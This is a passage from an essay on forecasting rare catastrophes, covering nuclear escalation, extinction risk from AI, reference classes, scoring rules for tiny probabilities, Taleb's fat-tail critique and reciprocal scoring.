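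The remaining disagreement is mostly about the second step, and concerns whether anyone can stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Samotsvety expected chances to de-escalate at every stage, and thought Russia would hesitate to hit the capital of a nuclear-armed country. Scoblic replied that strategists have argued about this since the start of the Cold War with almost no data, and that 18% implies 82% confidence that London would escape. Russian doctrine lists political centres as targets, and each side has a reason to fire first if it expects to lose its weapons on the ground. He also quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said of the annual war game, "It ends the same way every time", meaning with global nuclear war.

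Scoblic considered even odds reasonable for such an open question, then went up to 65%. Samotsvety answered that ignorance does not always mean 50%. If the possible outcomes are a single accident, a war confined to Ukraine, a war confined to Europe and a strike on somewhere like London, a person who knows nothing should give each 25%. Scoblic then asked why the list should have four entries. Someone could split "a war confined to Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country, and the probability of a strike on London would fall to one in six without any new evidence.

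Choosing a moderate-looking number can also be a mistake. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines a man who is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within fifty years and says 5%, because a lower number would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. This warning applies less to estimates of a nuclear strike on London, because nobody has shown that a strike on a capital would be rare once Russia and NATO were using nuclear weapons on each other.

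In October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, but only about a 0.02% chance that one would hit London in the next one to three months. The low London estimate depended almost entirely on confidence that a war could be contained. Even if the risk to London stayed at that level for a year, the two estimates imply that at most one or two in a hundred nuclear attacks in Ukraine would lead to a strike on London.

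Other specialists also disagree, though not always about the same step. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of escalation from one threshold to the next, such as from a nuclear alert to the use of a weapon in the region. Their estimates differed greatly. They disagreed about whether escalation could be controlled after first use, but they disagreed slightly more about which route to nuclear war was most likely and how much the original crisis would affect what followed.

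### A nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In larger surveys, respondents estimate the total probability directly instead of estimating each step. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the study's two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

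The experts also estimated how particular events would change their forecasts, which partly shows where their 5% comes from. The median expert gave a 25% chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. Someone who held all three views would put the risk at 10% with an invasion and 3.3% without one, so half of their 5% would come from futures in which China invades. The experts thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave it only a 5% chance.

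The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters' median was 1.8% for nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity, around 800 million people, by 2050. Any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the smaller catastrophe should be more likely, apart from the five-year difference in deadline. Yet it received little more than half the probability. Different superforecasters answered the two surveys, and opinions may have shifted in two years, but a policymaker who consulted both would still not know which number to use.

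Expert surveys have differed even more. In a 2005 survey of 79 specialists in nuclear proliferation and national security, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%, which Williams and colleagues convert to 2.2% a year. The 12 nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity at about 0.11% a year. Much of that difference comes from what the questions covered, since a single bomb would have counted as an attack in the 2005 survey.

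### Reference classes for extinction by AI

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the risk from AI. Depending on how he interprets and combines them, they give a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of intelligent species. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans reached their part of the world. If humans are the only suitable comparison, a species in our position has a 50% chance of dying out when something more intelligent arrives. But other apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows, none of them has driven another species to extinction. He therefore also averages the human record over larger groups of species.

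| Who counts as an intelligent newcomer | Large animal species lost per newcomer |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| All 8 great ape species | 6.25% |
| All 450 or so primate species | 0.11% |

The biological facts are the same in every row, but someone who thinks AI will resemble humans can defend 50%, while someone who thinks humans were an exception among clever animals can defend 0.11%. The answer changes again if we count genera, the larger groups to which species belong. About 67% of large-animal genera died out, and dividing that equally among the four genera of great apes gives 16.8% each, or about 1 in 6.

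To turn such a figure into a risk over fifty years, Freitas-Groff also has to assume how fast an AI would act. If it acted at the pace of a biological species, fifty years would be too short for any of the extinctions that took humans thousands of years, but if time is measured in computations instead, fifty years would be enough for all of them. He gives each assumption half the weight.

Past inventions are another of his classes. People have feared many of them, and none has caused human extinction. He starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which is like beginning the count with half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimate for the next one is

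0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven broad categories of invention gives 6.25%, and counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.61%, which roughly reproduces the range he reports, 0.61% to 6.33%. The result therefore depends on whether, for example, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb count as one invention or two. It also depends on the prior, because no extinction has been observed and the half extinction in the formula comes entirely from the prior. Laplace's rule, which starts with one extinction and one survival instead of half of each, would nearly double both figures. The survival record rules out little. Even if every threatening invention carried a 5.5% risk of extinction, humanity would have a 1% chance of surviving 81 of them.

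Estimates of extinction risk are lowest for known threats such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons, averaging 0.005% over fifty years. The highest of these estimates, 0.056%, comes from a study of biological terrorism that assumes a power law, a pattern in which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as the number of deaths rises. titotal extended a power law fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds and got 3 in a billion for the same period. The estimate for biological terrorism is nearly 200,000 times higher, although biological attacks are only one kind of terrorism. titotal advises against taking his number seriously, because the data cover only three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths and the calculation extends them by another seven.

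Across the classes, the weighted arithmetic mean is about 4% and the weighted geometric mean is about 0.03%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament both lie between these averages, so averaging the classes gives no reason to prefer one group's estimate over the other's.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and expects readers to adjust his figures. He acknowledges the complaint that such exercises turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the comparison it prefers. But he finds it useful to see which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Someone who gives 20%, for instance, has to rely on what humans did to other animals, because none of the other main reference classes has an average close to that.

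### One set of facts, two descriptions

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, takes the more radical view that there is no correct number, because even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would get different answers depending on how she described the problem. It contrasts two descriptions of building superhuman AI. Nick Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sees it as more like an asteroid heading for Earth.

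The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true)

If two theories predict the evidence equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The essay claims that this is true of AI, because both a safe world and a dangerous one would go years without catastrophe, the dangerous one until shortly before the end.

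The old odds must then come from somewhere else. One formal approach favors simpler theories by halving a theory's starting probability for every extra bit (binary digit) needed to state it. But a theory's length depends on the language used to state it. Suppose a "dangerous" theory implies a 50% chance of catastrophe and a "safe" theory implies 0.1%. In a language with ready-made words for runaway machines, the dangerous theory is three bits shorter, so it starts out eight times as likely as the safe one and the overall probability of catastrophe is 44%. In a language suited to institutions and medical trade-offs, the safe theory is three bits shorter and the overall probability is 6%. Years of uneventful data would not change either number.

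Asteroids are different because astronomers can track their orbits, and each new measurement narrows the range of possible paths. Two people who start with opposite expectations will therefore soon give nearly the same probability of impact, even if no asteroid of that size has hit the Earth in human history. titotal adds that it is much harder to estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid or survive the impact.

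New facts about AI may even push people further apart. If an AI finds thousands of security holes in software, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing beyond human control, while another may conclude that governments will finally act. The essay suggests that opponents agree in advance on warning signs and what each would mean, much as the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration looked for cruxes.

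Scoblic's question about the list of outcomes makes the same point informally. But the essay goes too far in saying that more data cannot help, because it assumes that the competing theories predict the same evidence, and real theories often don't. For example, a theory that predicted an AI catastrophe by 2030 will be less credible if none has happened by 2035. The argument applies most strongly to theories that predict nothing unusual until the catastrophe itself.

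### The argument against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, though not to making them as an academic exercise or to giving unique events probabilities in principle. They argue that a democratic state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A ban on publishing powerful AI models, for example, would place a heavy burden on some companies and researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

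The forecaster could point to similar cases. A car insurer's estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which it can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a forecaster mainly needs to know whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that none of these cases shows either. The spread in Freitas-Groff's results supports their argument.

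A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have data on thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some models estimate when computers will match the brain's computing power, but Narayanan and Kapoor find these models' assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids. The models also don't cover whether people would lose control of AI.

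That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster on extinction by AI, which they consider as far from those questions as an alien landing is from an election. They add that ordinary scores cannot show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters explained their numbers with the kind of speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer.

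Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that self-selection makes the estimates too high, among both forecasters and AI researchers. They say research has shown that domain experts forecast worse, so the superforecasters' estimates deserve more weight than the experts', if either deserves any. The studies comparing the two groups do not support such a general claim.

### What a decision implies without a number

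A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide which precautions to take. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the probability of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. By standard cost-benefit analysis, it is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it never states one.

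Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving numbers, though they reject such forecasts. They write that 15% is about a thousand times the risk they would be comfortable calling techno-optimistic, which puts that level near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares two probabilities, so it needs as much support as the forecasts they reject.

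Governments already act on estimates of this kind. The journalist Bob Woodward, cited in the Carnegie Endowment study, reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. This fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The agencies had neither a good reference class nor a tested theory, but waiting for one would also have been a decision about how to respond to the risk.

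Stating numbers also makes disagreement visible. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which readers took the phrase "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. In 1961, American military chiefs put the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba's chance of success at 30%, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as good odds. If Scoblic and Samotsvety had both called the danger to London "low but real", they might not have discovered that they disagreed mainly about whether a nuclear war could be contained.

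People can still misunderstand a forecast given as a number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she gave AI a 15% chance of causing doom, which many experts would consider terrifying. Scoblic worried that officials who read "0.067%" would stop paying attention. Both are good reasons to explain a number, but leaving it out would not have made Khan's view clearer.

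A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that if nobody knows whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, that is no reason to act as though it were 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor address this in a footnote, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom, so possible overestimates need more scrutiny than possible underestimates. This is a reasonable political principle for deciding who should bear the consequences of ignorance, and courts use a similar one, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk.

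### Policies for a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The London exchange shows how this can work. Scoblic's estimate was 15 times as high as Samotsvety's, yet he was staying in Washington, where he lived a few blocks from the White House, and said he would happily attend a conference in London. He expected conventional fighting between Russia and NATO to come first, which would give people time to leave. Staying put and watching for such fighting was sensible under both estimates.

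In the nuclear study, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk differed fivefold, but the two groups agreed fairly well on how much policy could reduce it. The experts thought six policies together would cut the risk by 50%, and the superforecasters thought 42%. One of the policies was a secure communications network connecting the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis.

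| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Reduction if the network exists | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of the network, without extra funding | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of the network, with $500 million | 25% | 18% |

According to the experts' figures, the money would raise the chance of a network by 10 percentage points, and the network would lower the risk by 1.25 points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people, the money would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' figures give 1,200 lives, at about $420,000 each. American agencies commonly consider it worth spending around $10 million to prevent one death, so the network is well worth the money by either group's estimates. Medians from separate questions don't strictly belong in one calculation, but even a considerable error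 would leave the cost per life below $10 million.

The conclusion still depends on a probability. With the superforecasters' other figures unchanged, the network is not worth its cost, at $10 million per life, if the risk of catastrophe is below about 0.04%. Calling the policy sound across a range of estimates therefore assumes that the true risk is unlikely to be lower than that. This assumption is much easier to defend than an estimate of 1% or 5%, but a sceptic can still ask for evidence.

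Only policies that pay for themselves without any catastrophe avoid the problem. For a policy with cost C and ordinary benefits B, which would cut the risk of a loss L by a fraction f, the lowest risk that justifies it is

(C − B) / (f × L)

If B is at least as large as C, the threshold is zero or below, and no estimate of the risk is needed. Better protection against hacking might meet this condition, since it would also be useful against ordinary criminals.

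A limit on AI development would probably fail a test that requires a policy to be worthwhile even at negligible risk, because its ordinary costs are high. People disagree about exactly these policies, and the test excludes them in advance, just as a risk estimate of zero would. The reader who said that the risk could be higher as well as lower asked for a second test of whether a policy would also be good if the risk were high. Few policies would pass both tests, and when the tests conflicted, a government would have to decide whether to take the low or the high end of the range more seriously.

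According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence doesn't claim to know the probability of catastrophe, and instead works out the best decision for values from 1% to 99%. Readers can then see where the recommendation changes, and need to agree only on whether the risk is above or below that point, although the evidence may not settle even that for a burdensome restriction on AI.

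## How far a track record can support a very small probability

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Participants' accuracy on the questions scored so far was unrelated to their estimates of risk, so it doesn't help us choose between the two medians. A longer forecasting record could help, but it would have to be very long.

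Suppose Lena puts the chance at 0.38% for every question in a series about unlikely events, Omar puts it at 3%, and one of them is right about how often such events happen.

### Evidence from events that do not happen

When the first event fails to happen, Lena had given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and Omar had given it 97%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Lena is right rise by a factor of

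0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027

After one non-event, someone who started out undecided between Lena and Omar would be 50.7% sure that Lena was right. If the events are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a hundred non-events favour Lena by a factor of about 14, and the same person would be 93% sure. If Omar were right, a hundred non-events would still occur about 5% of the time (0.97 to the 100th power).

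One event favours Omar by 0.03 / 0.0038, or 7.9 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 78 non-events. But if only one event happened in a hundred questions, the evidence overall would still favour Lena by 1.8 to 1.

### How many questions a score needs

Now suppose that Omar is right. Lena's expected Brier score is then worse than his by the square of the gap between their forecasts:

(0.03 − 0.0038)² = 0.000686

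Luck easily hides a penalty this small. On a single question, Lena scores 0.0009 better than Omar if nothing happens and 0.0515 worse if the event happens. These two results are 0.0524 apart, and the event happens 3% of the time, so the standard deviation of the difference is

0.0524 × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.00894

That is 13 times the penalty. Over n questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.00894/√n. Researchers commonly want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously, which requires

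n = (2 × 0.00894 / 0.000686)² ≈ 680

Omar's rate implies about 20 events in 680 questions, and Lena's implies two or three. The tournament had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025. If Omar is right, 38 questions like those in the example have a 31% chance of producing no events, in which case Lena would have the better score. After 100 questions, she would still have about a 19% chance of being ahead.

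The log score needs fewer questions because it punishes Lena more heavily when an event happens. Her score is then worse than Omar's by ln(0.03 / 0.0038) = 2.066, and it is better by 0.0267 when nothing happens. Her expected penalty is

0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.0361

The standard deviation is (2.066 + 0.0267) × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.357, so the number of questions is

n = (2 × 0.357 / 0.0361)² ≈ 390

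This is still ten times as many as the tournament had resolved.

Asking about each year separately doesn't help. If the risk is constant from 2022 to 2100, Omar's 3% amounts to about 0.039% a year and Lena's 0.38% to about 0.005%. Telling these annual forecasts apart by Brier score takes more than 50,000 independent questions, because about 20 events still have to happen.

### Why correlated questions make matters worse

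All these totals assume that the questions are independent. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 680 questions are worth 87, and no number of questions is ever worth more than 100. An organiser could ask thousands and still be unable to tell Lena from Omar. Yet a correlation of 0.01 looks negligible. It means that when one event happens, the probability of each of the others rises from 3% to about 4%.

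Questions about catastrophes are probably more closely related than that. A war between nuclear powers or a sudden jump in what AI can do would decide many of them at once. Recruiting more forecasters would not solve the problem, because they would all be answering questions about the same events.

### What survivors can observe

For extinction itself, even the factor of 1.027 is doubtful. Anyone who compares the forecasts in 2101 will find that humanity survived, whichever forecaster was right. Given that someone is there to look, the probability of seeing survival is 100% on both Lena's view and Omar's, so the factor is 1. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should reason this way or count their own survival as evidence. If they should reason this way, even a hundred such periods without extinction would not favour Lena.

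Lena would still get the better Brier score, because only survivors can calculate it. A forecast of p then scores p² whatever the true risk, so saying zero gets the best score, whatever the forecaster believes.

Most people would probably survive a limited nuclear war, so decades without one are evidence that the risk is low, though not very strong evidence. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. A yearly risk of 5% would leave a 28% chance of no war in 25 years, so that outcome is less than four times as likely under the smaller risk.

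### Calibration near zero

No one can have a track record of predicting human extinction, so the case for trusting Lena's forecast has to rest on her record on other questions. Relying on that record means assuming that people who are accurate when they say 20% or 60% about the next few months are also accurate when they say 1% about the next few decades.

The intelligence tournament left out very unlikely events, so it did not test whether a good track record supports a forecaster's very small probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, wrote that nobody had yet tested whether selecting and training superforecasters produces teams that can handle extreme risks. They also accepted that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

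Published calibration figures can hide large errors near zero. The superforecasters' teams had a calibration error of 0.009 in the fourth season. Someone who said 0.38% on every question when the true probability was 3% would have a smaller error, 0.0014 on the same doubled scale. The organisers of the Johns Hopkins disease contest grouped probabilities into bands of five percentage points, which puts 0.38% and 3% in the same band.

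The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues used an even coarser scale. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and when some of them complained, the researchers told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Lena and Omar would both have answered 0%, which the researchers would have changed to 1% to calculate the log score.

Psychologists have often found in experiments that people overestimate small probabilities. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, the risk theorist and former options trader Nassim Taleb (2019) accepts that the finding is robust in experiments but objects to applying it to real dangers. People asked about deaths from floods or tornadoes may be thinking about how bad such an event could be as well as how likely it is.

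Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. This general tendency is a reason to suspect that specialists exaggerate threats, but it doesn't show how often the events they call 1% likely happen.

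In the long-range study, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of two percentage points and underestimated border changes by the same amount. When specialists gave a border change less than a 50% chance, it happened 9% of the time, compared with 2% for new nuclear powers. These figures include all the forecasts of zero, so "virtually impossible" may have meant something different in each field. Halving or doubling everyone's small probabilities would therefore have improved one set of forecasts and worsened the other.

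A direct test of a very small probability would require many forecasts. To be 95% confident that the events a group calls 0.38% likely happen no more often than that, a researcher would need about 790 independent forecasts of such events, none of which happened.

### Nuclear proliferation and border changes over 25 years

For a track record to transfer, skill must also last over decades. Old long-range forecasts rarely help to show whether it does. Open Philanthropy notes that many are too imprecise to score, and that the information needed to check others may be secret or hard to find.

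The long-range study is one of the few exceptions. It had 13 participants in 1988, including 4 specialists in nuclear proliferation. In 1997 it had 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation and 9 in border disputes and secession. Participants estimated the probability that each country would declare itself a nuclear power and, in 1997, that particular borders would change. The table shows their average answers for the 25-year period.

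| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that became declared nuclear powers | 72% | 52% |
| Countries that did not | 9% | 13% |
| Brier score, nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders that changed | 37% | 41% |
| Borders that did not | 14% | 14% |
| Brier score, borders | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups did better than a forecaster who knew the overall frequency of change in advance and gave it as every answer, which would have scored 0.10 for nuclear powers and 0.17 for borders. So useful forecasting over 25 years is possible, at least on these subjects, but expertise helped with only one of them. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), reports that the proliferation specialists identified more of the real cases at any given rate of false alarms over all three periods studied (5, 10 and 25 years), while the border specialists had no such consistent lead.

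Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists did better on nuclear weapons because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why borders change. In 1997, one specialist wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Judging by the forecasts, most proliferation specialists shared that specialist's view and other participants did not.

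However, the specialists' success depends on the three countries that went nuclear. The main statistical test treated 126 combinations of country, survey year and period as separate, so Pakistan's tests in 1998 counted as five correct answers for anyone who had expected them. Sceptics can also say that the specialists' opinions happened to suit that period of history. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists kept their lead when the comparison included only those three countries, and when it added Iran or several other suspected proliferators.

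The study provides little evidence about very small probabilities because the researchers deliberately chose subjects on which change was uncommon but not extremely rare. About 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved "yes" within 25 years.

In 1997, participants also gave the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others |
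|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Because nuclear weapons have not been used, the specialists have the better Brier score over the first 25 years, about 0.01 compared with 0.06. But by the method used for Lena and Omar, that record favours a forecast of 11% over one of 18% by a factor of only 1.09. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 2047 and 2097, so for those dates it makes little difference which group people trust.

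Short questions also don't test how well forecasters add up risk over long periods. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, and people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. When participants gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, their forecasts for later dates usually rose more slowly than a constant risk would imply. A forecaster could therefore be accurate about next year and still underestimate the risk by 2100.

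### Taleb's objection and the COVID-19 exchange

Taleb has a different objection, which would apply even if forecasters were well calibrated near zero. He thinks yes-or-no questions measure the wrong thing because they leave out the size of the outcome. He describes a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up but has bet on it going down. The trader is consistent, because he expects a rise to be small and a fall to be very large, and his bet depends on size as well as probability.

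This matters most when harm is fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. In a common model, the probability that an event kills more than x people falls off as

P(X > x) ≈ L × x^(−α)

where L is a constant and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the events that exceed a high threshold K have an average size of K × α / (α − 1). With α = 1.15, that is 7.7 times the threshold. A forecaster who correctly gives a 1% chance to more than a million deaths has therefore said little about how many deaths to expect.

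If the tail exponent α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, estimated an α below 1 for pandemic deaths, which makes their distribution extremely fat-tailed. Exponential growth may be one reason. If the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution with parameter λ, the probability that the outcome eʳ exceeds x is x^(−λ), so fairly ordinary variation in growth rates produces a fat-tailed distribution of deaths.

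The *International Journal of Forecasting* published a debate about what this meant for COVID-19. John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that early predictions had been badly wrong. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, a paper on emergency medical services, quotes their reasons, including poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and a lack of expertise in crucial disciplines. Ioannidis had already complained in March 2020 that governments were making decisions without reliable data.

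Taleb (2020) wrote that the forecasters and their critics were both mistaken. He argued that the forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had turned out right, because a single number can't describe a fat-tailed risk. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) add that poor data is a reason to act sooner. By analogy, they say, passengers who doubt their pilot's skill should get off the plane while they still can, without waiting for more evidence.

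Taleb and colleagues also dispute a comparison with driving. Ioannidis and other colleagues had calculated that in 17 of 24 badly affected places, the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 for a person under 65 was about the same as the risk of dying while driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues reply that car accidents aren't contagious. Their reply is convincing on policy, because the comparison can help an individual judge a risk at a known stage of an epidemic, but a government can't use it to estimate how many people will be at risk a month later.

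The two sides also disagreed about the evidence for fat tails. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner said that studying only large pandemics was selection bias, since there must have been tens of millions of outbreaks with only a couple of deaths. Taleb and colleagues answered that the research was explicitly about pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random samples of 30 from its 72 pandemics gave similar values of α. That supports their account of how deadly pandemics can become, but it doesn't show how often a small outbreak grows into a pandemic, which was what people needed to know in January 2020.

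Taleb and colleagues also point out that a warning looks like a failed forecast if it changes people's behaviour, so in any track record a forecaster who ignored the danger gets the better score. When Anthony Fauci warned in June 2020 that the United States could reach 100,000 infections a day, he was describing what would happen if people did not act.

### How much fat tails matter for extinction

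Taleb's objection is weaker for extinction than for smaller disasters, because extinction does not vary in size. No disaster can kill more people than are alive, so the average toll above a threshold is always finite. The table assumes a limit of 8 billion deaths and shows the average toll above the threshold as a multiple of the threshold.

| Threshold | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 9 | 89 |
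| 10 million deaths | 6.7 | 28 |
| 800 million deaths | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 1 |

Two people could agree completely on the probability of an event that kills at least a million people and still differ tenfold on the expected number of deaths. They could hardly differ if the threshold were the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. A government that had a correct probability of extinction would know nearly everything it needed to know about the expected toll.

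Getting that probability right is the difficult part, and Taleb's warning that small errors in probability can have huge consequences still applies. With 8 billion people alive, Lena's 0.38% means 30 million expected deaths and Omar's 3% means 240 million. Despite this difference of 210 million deaths, their Brier scores would differ by less than a thousandth of a point if the event didn't happen.

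### Better probabilities and preparation for extremes

Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it used tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that superforecasting was never meant to assess such risks. They say the intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and that these answers can give early warning of something worse. They compare Taleb's complaint to dismissing a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away.

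Tetlock, Lu and Mellers treat distinguishing real threats from false ones as the forecasters' task, and deciding how many false alarms to accept as the policymakers' task. They illustrate this with hypothetical figures based roughly on the intelligence tournament.

| Share of real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
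| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Taleb wants governments to accept more false alarms to avoid missing a disaster. Better forecasters reduce the number of false alarms this requires, so Tetlock, Lu and Mellers consider his goal compatible with efforts to improve forecasting.

The figures also show that a government gains less from skilled forecasters as it tries to catch a larger share of real threats, even if their skill carries over fully to rare events. Suppose that 1% of possible threats are real. If a government wants to catch 84% of the real ones, it will have about 59 false alarms for every real threat with superforecasters and 79 with ordinary forecasters. If it wants to catch 99%, the numbers are 90 and 96.

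However, no government can prepare fully for everything. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that some claims of risk are frivolous, and they limit their precautionary rule to dangers that spread by contagion or otherwise multiply, and that threaten whole systems. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers argue that deciding which claims are frivolous already involves judging probability, and that without such judgements anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a proven record.

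That is a good argument for using probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell 0.38% from 3%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers agree that extreme risks call for different methods, such as asking for a whole range of possible death tolls and using the log score.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks and that tournaments are incompatible with the methods designed to assess them. The main such method is extreme value theory, which uses the largest events on record to estimate how likely even larger ones are. The Dutch use it to decide how high to build their dykes. It works for floods, and perhaps for pandemics, because there are records of past extremes, but it has no more data on extinction caused by AI than a forecasting tournament does.

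## Methods for judging forecasts whose outcomes cannot be observed

Researchers can judge a forecast without waiting for the outcome by paying forecasters to predict one another's answers, testing experts on related questions with known answers, asking which earlier events would change a long-range forecast, or varying how they ask for very small probabilities. A forecast can pass such a test because it is true, because it agrees with other forecasts, because the forecaster worked hard on it, or because it is coherent, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with the rules of probability.

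### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters with good records into two panels that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other panel's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that a forecaster who expects the other panel to look for the truth will do best by looking for it too.

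In a simplified version of their model, a forecaster's own estimate is t and she expects the other panel's median to be m. She cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, so answering f costs her

α(f − t)² + π(f − m)²

which is smallest at

f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks the other panel is unbiased, she expects m to equal t, so her best answer is her honest estimate. A larger prize then gives her a reason to do more research.

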